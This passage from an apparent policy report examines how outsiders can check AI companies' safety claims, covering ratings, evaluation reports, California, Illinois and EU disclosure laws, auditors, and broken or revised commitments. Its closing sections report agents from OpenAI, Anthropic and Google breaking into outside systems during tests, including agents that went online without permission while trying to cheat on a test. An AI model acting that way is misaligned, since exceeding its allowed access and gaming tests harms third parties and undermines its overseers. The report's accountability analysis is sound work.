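The three studies put the companies in roughly the same order, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the studies overlap in their methods and sources. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence, and all three studies rely heavily on what companies publish. If a company's documents are misleading, all three studies may be wrong in the same way. The institute says that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume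 that official reports are truthful, which seriously limits how much its study can help readers judge whether to believe those claims.

### What companies can say in reply

A company with a poor score can say that its practice is better than its documentation. This may well be true, and Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate a company that does careful work but writes little about it. They may also overrate one that writes well but doesn't follow through. Outsiders can't distinguish between these two companies using the documents alone, but the careful one could fix the problem by publishing more or letting someone inspect its work.

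Publishing more has drawbacks for companies, however. Competitors read the documents, and a lawyer may warn that a precise promise is easier to sue over than a vague one. Stelling and colleagues reply that this exposure is the accountability a framework is supposed to provide. They are right from the public's point of view, but the exposure gives every company a reason to keep its wording vague.

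Some companies reject the rubric's idea of good practice. Cohere's framework omits the danger of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves because, according to Cohere, research on how likely this is lacks "methodological maturity". The framework scored no more than 10% for justifying its omissions, presumably because the graders found that explanation too thin. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic reverse its retreat on pausing unilaterally. Anthropic defends the retreat, and grades can't show which of them is right about the effects of a pause.

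I find the objection about paperwork more troubling than any of these. If governments or customers begin to reward high scores, companies will learn which statements raise their scores. Wan and colleagues find that companies score considerably higher when they prepare their own reports and engage more with the researchers. That is fine for an index of transparency, because those companies have disclosed more, but it would be much worse for an index that people read as a measure of safety.

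### From a test result to "safe"

A company can publish its test results in full and still not explain why they show that a model is safe. Zach Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch, made this complaint in 2025 about the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, arguing that they mostly failed to support the companies' conclusions, especially on biological weapons and hacking.

He illustrates the problem with OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but had not reached that point. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on the first that OpenAI thought the test was nearly too easy to be useful, and it matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three.

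OpenAI didn't say what score would have counted as dangerous, so readers can't conclude "not yet dangerous" from those results. Beating the experts is alarming if the tests measure what an attacker needs, and otherwise no score on them could show that the model is safe.

OpenAI might have had a good answer. Making a weapon takes practical laboratory skill, and a model could outperform an expert on written questions without being able to help a beginner do the laboratory work. A company can test this with a human uplift trial, in which two groups of novices attempt the same harmless laboratory task, only one group uses the model, and researchers compare the results.

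Stein-Perlman also thought that weak testing made models look less capable than they were. A tester might withhold a tool that real users have, or allow one attempt where users would try several times. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research and later recalculated it with several attempts, which raised it to about 0.72. Extra attempts can raise a score this much because a model that solves a problem in 15% of independent attempts will solve it at least once in eight attempts about 73% of the time.

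In another case, outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, and the model's score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepted that this model wasn't dangerous, so Meta had reached the right conclusion from bad evidence. He also admitted that he had picked striking examples, because the companies published too little for a systematic comparison. Companies didn't always conclude that their models were safe. In the same period, Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 4 model might have dangerous biological capabilities and gave it stronger safeguards.

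Newer reports have fixed part of this problem. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with documenting how they try to draw out a model's full abilities, including tests on versions trained not to refuse requests. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report divides its reasoning on misalignment into eight claims, so critics can at least identify which step they dispute.

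The institute's panel found that safety frameworks still rarely give numerical thresholds, which leaves the public unsure what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. The institute also reports that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the index assessed, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Readers in 2026 could learn more about how a company tested its model than readers in 2025 could, but they often still couldn't tell what result would have changed the company's decisions.

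### Readers at city hall

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what AI vendors tell officials who have to decide, for example, whether a city should buy a chatbot. Such officials are more typical readers than graders with a 65-point rubric. The researchers analysed 39 completed copies of a form with 23 open questions that the GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks sellers of AI products to fill in. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

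Vendors described their products' purposes well but said much less about whether the products worked. Of the 39 forms, 21 contained no performance results, though in 18 of those the vendor mentioned a way of measuring performance. In another form, the vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but an official can't tell whether that is impressive without knowing which questions the vendor asked. None of the vendors reported results on a public dataset that someone else could use to repeat the test.

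Vendors gave understandable reasons. Several treated the form as an advertisement, because the coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed forms and a form may be the first thing a potential customer sees. They also worried that competitors could use freedom-of-information requests to obtain anything they told a government, and one described the company's methods as "our edge".

Not all readers wanted technical detail. One official only wanted to know how the product would solve the problem. Others did want detail, particularly about training data, but agencies often lack the staff to interpret it. Many rely instead on general security certificates, which contain little information about bias or how a model behaves. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete.

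Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form is a poor basis for judging quality but can usefully start a conversation. One official recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it trusted the agency not to use the answer against it, and the two sides could then work on the problem together. Unlike an ordinary reader of a system card, a buyer can also ask follow-up questions and refuse to sign.

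This evidence comes from a small group of vendors, many of them tiny compared with OpenAI or Anthropic, and the researchers worked closely with the coalition. But frontier developers contribute to the problem, because many of these vendors build on models from companies such as OpenAI. When an official asks what data such a product was trained on, even a vendor willing to disclose everything may be unable to answer, because the company that trained the underlying model never disclosed it.

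## What the law requires companies to disclose and have audited

Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety information. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws share a template, including the thresholds that decide which companies they cover. The European Union's AI Act dates from 2024, and a code of practice that spells out its rules for general-purpose models followed in July 2025.

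| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (as amended) | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers whose models took over 10²⁶ operations to train; most duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same | Much the same | All providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
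| What they must publish | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Much the same | Much the same, plus information from audits | Summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where needed |
| Who verifies it | Nobody routinely | A state oversight office, without compulsory audits | An independent auditor, every year | The EU's AI Office, which can test models itself |
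| Who may see the unpublished part | Office of Emergency Services, in summary | The oversight office | The emergency management agency, in summary; auditors | The AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Civil penalties, with a separate figure for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

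The EU gives its regulator the most power. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, and the Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate, two thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

Signing the EU's code is voluntary, but it gives a company an easier way to show that it complies with the Act. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, while the public gets summaries at most. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

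### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 is the oldest of the three state laws and the template for the other two. The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of unreleased models, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its own models internally.

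These requirements concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also happen in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or it escapes its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that gives harmful advice to a suicidal teenager falls outside SB 53, so general consumer law covers a company's claims about that risk.

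With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include these summaries in a system card. The developer does not have to use outside evaluators, so it can comply by stating that none took part.

Large developers must also send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their assessments of models for internal use. The change matters because much of the trouble in 2026 happened during tests inside companies.

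SB 53 lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the original for five years. But the law doesn't require the company to show the original to anyone, so the Attorney General would presumably have to open an investigation to find out whether a redaction was justified.

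Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It requires no injury, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

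In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). If nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion, SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack only if the agents' behaviour met every part of the fourth definition. Anthropic's three intrusions are even less likely to qualify, because a contractor had accidentally connected the test environment to the internet, so the models may not have needed to deceive anyone.

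Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knew about these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. That seems right for Anthropic but is a little too strong for OpenAI, since Hugging Face had also noticed the attack. The gap in the law was partly deliberate. According to the Assembly analysis, changes to the bill narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

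The same changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million roughly every eight minutes. Only large developers face the penalty, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers.

### Proving that "very low" is misleading

The ban on false or misleading statements comes closest to making companies answer for their safety claims. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bars a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bars a large developer from making such a statement about whether it follows its framework. The ban isn't limited to official documents, so it could cover an interview or a social media post. A company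 could also break it by exaggerating the danger of its model to impress customers.

The exception is for statements that a company made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances".

Suppose a large developer writes, "We believe the catastrophic risk from this model is very low, but not negligible." California's Attorney General could easily show that the sentence is about catastrophic risk, but showing that it is false would be much harder. The rating has no number attached, so even a catastrophe the following year wouldn't refute it. The words "we believe" add to the difficulty by making the sentence partly a claim about what people at the company thought.

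He would do better to look for evidence that the company knew something its readers didn't. If its own testers had estimated the risk at one in twenty, or if it had left out the tests the model failed, the sentence could be misleading whatever the true risk was. But the company holds that evidence, so he would need a reason to investigate before seeing it.

The company could then invoke the exception, which requires the statement to be both sincere and reasonable. SB 53 doesn't specify which side has to prove this. The second requirement matters because, as the experiments on self-serving judgement suggest, sincere people can easily talk themselves into a convenient conclusion. An executive who honestly believed the risk was very low, but never looked at the failed tests, might meet the first requirement and fail the second. But courts have few agreed standards for judging what is reasonable.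 If every company tests for hidden aims in the same inadequate way, an inadequate test may look like normal practice.

A specific claim, such as that biological-weapons classifiers run on every platform, is much easier to disprove than a general one, and the dispute would then be about whether the company made the claim in good faith and whether it was reasonable. The law therefore exposes companies to the most risk for specific claims, which are also the most useful to readers.

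Companies may respond by saying less. A commenter on the forum post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* worried that the safest course for a company would be to avoid mentioning catastrophic risk in interviews or on its website. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. But the worry seems reasonable for anything the law doesn't require, such as a researcher's blog post about a strange result.

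### Publishing a plan, following it and having someone check

SB 53 requires companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and Illinois adds an audit requirement. If a company states in its framework, "We test every new model for help with biological weapons before release," a law that required only publication would still let it skip the tests. A duty to follow the framework would make skipping them illegal, but outsiders might never hear about it. An auditor with access to the test records could find out.

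None of the three duties requires the company to write a good plan. If its framework read "we will consider testing where appropriate", the company could comply by holding a short meeting and deciding that testing wasn't appropriate, and an auditor could confirm that the meeting took place. This is a serious weakness given how vague SaferAI's graders found the 2025 frameworks.

SB 53 also lets companies change their plans. After a material change, a large developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but doesn't need anyone's approval. Publication puts some pressure on the developer, since critics can compare the versions and competitors can point out that their own plans are stricter.

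Even a fairly clear promise can be hard to enforce. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were still off on its contractor platforms in the first months of 2026, after SB 53 took effect. The law doesn't count access that a company gives third parties mainly to develop or evaluate a model as deployment, and this exception seems to cover contractors who rate answers. But the law also requires frameworks to cover internal use. Whether the lapse was a breach would depend on what Anthropic's framework promised for those platforms.

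In the best-known accusation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity capability as a precaution. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own over long periods, and it didn't think GPT-5.3-Codex could. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law.

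The dispute is about the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI wrote. The good-faith exception wouldn't settle it, because it covers statements, not failures to follow the framework. A judge would have to decide what the framework required, but the Midas Project couldn't ask for that ruling, since only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The accusation is still some evidence that compulsory publication helps outsiders, because nobody could have compared the framework with the capability rating if they hadn't both been public.

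California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of his complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he is seeking $2,500 per violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. He also wants the court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for financial penalties. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

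Illinois's new AI safety law should eventually make breaches easier to find, because large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin a year after the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), so Illinois will still rely on companies' own accounts throughout 2027. Companies will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

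Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. This is an improvement, because an auditor might have discovered the missing classifiers within a year if the audit had covered the contractor platforms. But the word "retain" suggests that the developer will hire the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the reform. An auditor who checks compliance also may have no say over whether the framework is strong enough.

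### Rules for the auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws regulating AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that neither law requires developers to get an audit, though the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that audits are now compulsory.

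AB 1405 sets minimum rules for AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, they must register with California's Government Operations Agency before selling an audit of whether an AI system's controls comply with state law. They may not check their own earlier work or take a job in which a financial or other interest would probably impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the company for what is being audited. In each report, they must state its limitations and whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and they must keep the evidence for ten years.

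SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of auditor, the Independent Verification Organisation, for those who can show the state that they have expertise in AI risk. A company has some incentive to use one, because if someone sues it over harm from a model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Nobody yet knows how much weight courts will give these audits. If they give them a lot, companies will want audits, especially lenient ones.

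An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write standards for these assessments, including advanced standards for companies that went well beyond the legal minimum, according to another California State Assembly committee analysis. The signed law gives the work to the Government Operations Agency instead. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. An executive order Newsom issued on 18 September 2026 gives the agency until 1 May to publish the criteria for the higher tier. Mondaq gives the deadline for opening the auditor registry as 1 May in one place and 1 December in another.

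The agency's recommendations of November 2026 go much further. The state would write the baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training and deployment, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) reports that licensed verifiers would turn those standards into test procedures and give regulators unredacted findings. This would fix the problem of weak plans, because companies would no longer set their own minimum, and it would let regulators see what SB 53 allows companies to redact.

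The recommendations include a version of the Gujarat reform. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them. It quotes Rif Saurous of METR telling a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. The plan would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 48 hours.

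None of this was law when Wiblin urged people to support it in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, shortly before the legislature's return on 7 December 2026. He reported that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, had pledged to follow through.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would create licensed verification bodies for the whole country. Freedman and Hadfield write that these bodies would judge whether a company's framework "actually keep[s] catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds". That is much harder to judge than whether the company followed its framework, and somebody would have to decide what "acceptable" means. Freedman and Hadfield compare this work with financial auditing, but financial auditors check the books against detailed accounting rules that took decades to develop. AI auditors would have to work while people were still writing the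 rules.

Freedman and Hadfield both have a stake in the idea. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes it, and Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised California, so the state and federal proposals are not independent endorsements of it. The bill's prospects in Washington looked poor at the end of 2026. Wiblin thought Congress did not quite have the votes to pass rules like California's over a presidential veto.

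### The case against these laws

Compliance costs money, and companies may have to follow slightly different rules in every state, a patchwork that Levi and colleagues warn about. But the burden of disclosure alone looks small for the companies that bear most of it. Ten compliance staff at $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year, which is 0.8% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and less than 0.01% for Anthropic. Because the state laws share a template, one framework can probably satisfy several states with small changes. Continuous testing under California's new proposals would cost far more than disclosure, and a delayed release might cost the most.

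Protecting trade secrets is a stronger reason to oppose publication than to oppose inspection. A competitor could learn a lot from a detailed account of how a company trains and tests its models, but a state official or an auditor with a duty of confidentiality isn't a competitor. Redaction mostly solves this problem, though a company can abuse it if nobody checks the originals.

The security objection is harder to answer, because it applies to inspection as well. Criminals could use a published list of the attacks that defeat a model's safeguards, or a confidential copy stolen from a government office. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to staff who need to know. That is sensible, but a small agency may struggle to keep out hackers whom the AI companies themselves find hard to stop. Regulators could reduce the danger by inspecting the most sensitive records on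 the company's premises and taking away only their own conclusions.

Rules can also go out of date. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report with twelve co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may lock in bad policies, and governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. The report's answer is to let companies design their own safety practices, make them disclose the evidence, and give public bodies the means to verify it. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI, both of which the report discloses.)

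The best argument for letting companies write their own frameworks is that they can replace a useless test in a week. If a legislature had fixed a list of compulsory tests in 2025, it might have chosen several that models now pass or fail for reasons that reveal little about their safety. But companies can also drop a test because it has become inconvenient. A regulator that could update minimum standards without a new law each time would partly avoid both problems, provided its staff understood the tests.

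The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may also become outdated. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, SB 53 won't cover those models. The legislature anticipated this and required California's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. However, the department can only recommend changes, and its review covers which models and developers count as frontier, not which incidents companies have to report.

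## Cases in which company statements can be compared with later events

Outsiders can rarely check a company's safety claims against later events. They can do so when a company promises to do something specific by a specific point, or when its models are found on somebody else's computers. Both have happened several times since 2023.

### A safety level that Anthropic left undefined

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company defined ASL-2 for the models of the time and ASL-3 for the next, more dangerous level, and promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Keeping that promise would mean deciding on precautions for a dangerous model before building it.

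In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the same day that the policy then in force contained no public definition of ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. But that policy lacked the "warning sign evaluations" Anthropic had also promised in 2023, which were tests to show that a model was approaching a threshold.

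Anthropic's later account supports the critics. In February 2026, nine months after it reached ASL-3, Anthropic wrote that it had "intentionally left the later ASLs (ASL-4 and beyond) largely undefined" because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. That difficulty was a sensible reason to leave the levels undefined, but it was also a reason not to make the promise.

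A marked-up PDF on Anthropic's website discussed the change, but the main list of revisions did not mention it. That list does record another change from May 2025, which Anthropic called minor. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders who were working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. This made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first applied it.

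### The pledge to pause

The 2023 policy also said that if Anthropic fell behind on safeguards, the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* interprets this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. Anthropic removed the pledge on 24 February 2026.

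Anthropic announced the new policy itself and published its reasons. It said its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial had also given ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the higher levels alone. It cited RAND, a research organisation, which considers its own top standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

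The point about safeguards is a strange argument for dropping the pledge, because Anthropic had promised to pause when safeguards were unavailable, and that is the situation it was describing. Its argument about governments is better. In 2023 the company had hoped that governments would recognize the danger and coordinate a response by the time models became dangerous. If they don't, a company that pauses alone may lose its lead without making anyone safer.

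Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition", though it had competitors in 2023 too, in a statement to Business Insider quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

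Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. She quotes a defence of the change by Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. He said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had given in to it. But on 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, the company had said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

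If Karnofsky is right, removing the pledge may have made Anthropic more honest in its risk ratings, and it could raise its rating to "low" in August partly because the higher rating had so few consequences for the company. Anthropic could also have relieved the pressure on its ratings by keeping the pledge and letting someone else decide when a model had crossed a threshold.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, says that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word and that some now regard all such commitments as worthless. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which was always true and doesn't oblige the company to do anything.

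### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team, saying it would spread the work across its other research. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune magazine reported that the team never received anything close to 20%, citing unnamed people familiar with the team.

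OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had in July 2023, which would become a smaller share of its total as the company grew. If OpenAI had 100 units then and doubled its total every year, the promised 20 units would be 1.25% of the 1,600 units it had four years later. OpenAI also didn't say whether the team would get its share at once or gradually. Even if the team got very little in the first year, OpenAI could still have intended to keep the promise, until it disbanded the team. Only people who could see how OpenAI allocated its chips could check what the team was getting, and the public learned of the shortage because some of them left or talked to a reporter.

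### When is a revision learning?

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and reported four ways in which it had fallen short. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, which outsiders would probably never have known otherwise. It responded by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, on the grounds that rushing makes the tests worse. That may be right, but in three of the four cases, part of the remedy was to change the policy. Companies need to revise their safety promises to correct the mistakes of 2023, but a company that changes its policy every time it falls short will never be in breach for long.

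A revision is easier to justify if the company's reason for it depends on something it has learned since making the promise. Anthropic has since found that biology tests can't settle how dangerous a model is, and governments have disappointed it, but it already knew it had competitors. The pause decision therefore looks like a mixture of learning and retreat, though Anthropic was at least open about it. The change to the ASL-4 promise is harder to justify, because the difficulty of planning for distant models was obvious in 2023, and the company did little to draw attention to it.

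In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that one week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Because the company announced this exception only after the model had failed, it is hard to regard as learning. Outsiders could spot the problem because xAI had published a numerical threshold, which most companies avoid doing.

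A vaguer promise gives a company more discretion over how to comply. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations after "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on one difficult test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied. The spokesperson said only when pressed that Google had run additional evaluations and found the model safe to launch, which may well be true.

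### Agents that reached outside systems

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) from three companies broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests or training. The table shows how long each company took to discover this and how much longer it was before the public knew. Delays are shown as ranges where a source gives only a month or part of a month.

| Whose agents, and what they reached | Began | Company found out | Public found out | Start to discovery | Discovery to public |
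|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic: three organisations | April | 24 July | 30 July | 85–114 days | 6 days |
| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | 54 days | 43 days |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July | 18 September | 51–91 days | 49–59 days |

Hugging Face noticed the first of these attacks and stopped the intruders. It announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected its own agents to it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

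In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its cybersecurity tests "run in a highly isolated environment". Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) showed that this was wrong. Agents had first accessed the internet without permission on 26 May, eight weeks before the announcement. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July, but agents were online again by 8 July.

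The company may have believed what it wrote. An internal team had seen some of the forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but OpenAI says its significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. It is also a good example of Bovens's problem of many hands. (OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).)

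OpenAI said the attack happened because the agents were trying to cheat on a test and rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The company now calls the attack a "warning shot".

The Anthropic and Google cases had a common cause. Both companies used Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests AI systems, and both believed that its test environment had no internet connection. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it accepts that this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

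In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It noted that its newest model had stopped once it recognised that it was in a real system. But Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on each time. By the end of August, about a month later, Anthropic had corrected its explanation to a less flattering one, blaming faults in alignment as well as poor security.

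The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Irregular told Google about the hacks at the end of July, and that Google confirmed them in September after the Wall Street Journal had found out. Google said it had made sure the three companies knew, but saw no need to tell the public because Gemini had done no damage and had stopped after identifying the companies as real. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Google believed its safety checks had worked as intended.

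That explanation is partly reasonable, since companies don't announce every minor security problem. But Google assessed the seriousness of its own incident and used that assessment to decide whether outsiders could assess it too. Anthropic published its case even though its newest model had also stopped by itself. For about seven weeks, then, Google had disclosed less than competitors with similar lapses, a difference outsiders normally can't detect. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed security breaches by then.

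In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI first warned the agency 83 days later. The portal held statistics, not patient records, and ministers described the effect as minor. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August and emailed the agency 29 days later, at an address for tips from the public. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company attributes the gap to "validating and investigating the facts".

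OpenAI was responsible for only part of the delay. Services Australia took a day and a half to notice the email, and the prime minister's office heard about it only after nine days. The public found out five days later, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it.

After the outside criticism, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company's response had not been good enough. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), he said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. The Australian government accepted the recommendations of an urgent review, including compulsory reporting of such incidents, and OpenAI said it would support a disclosure law.

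### When self-assessment led a company to hold back

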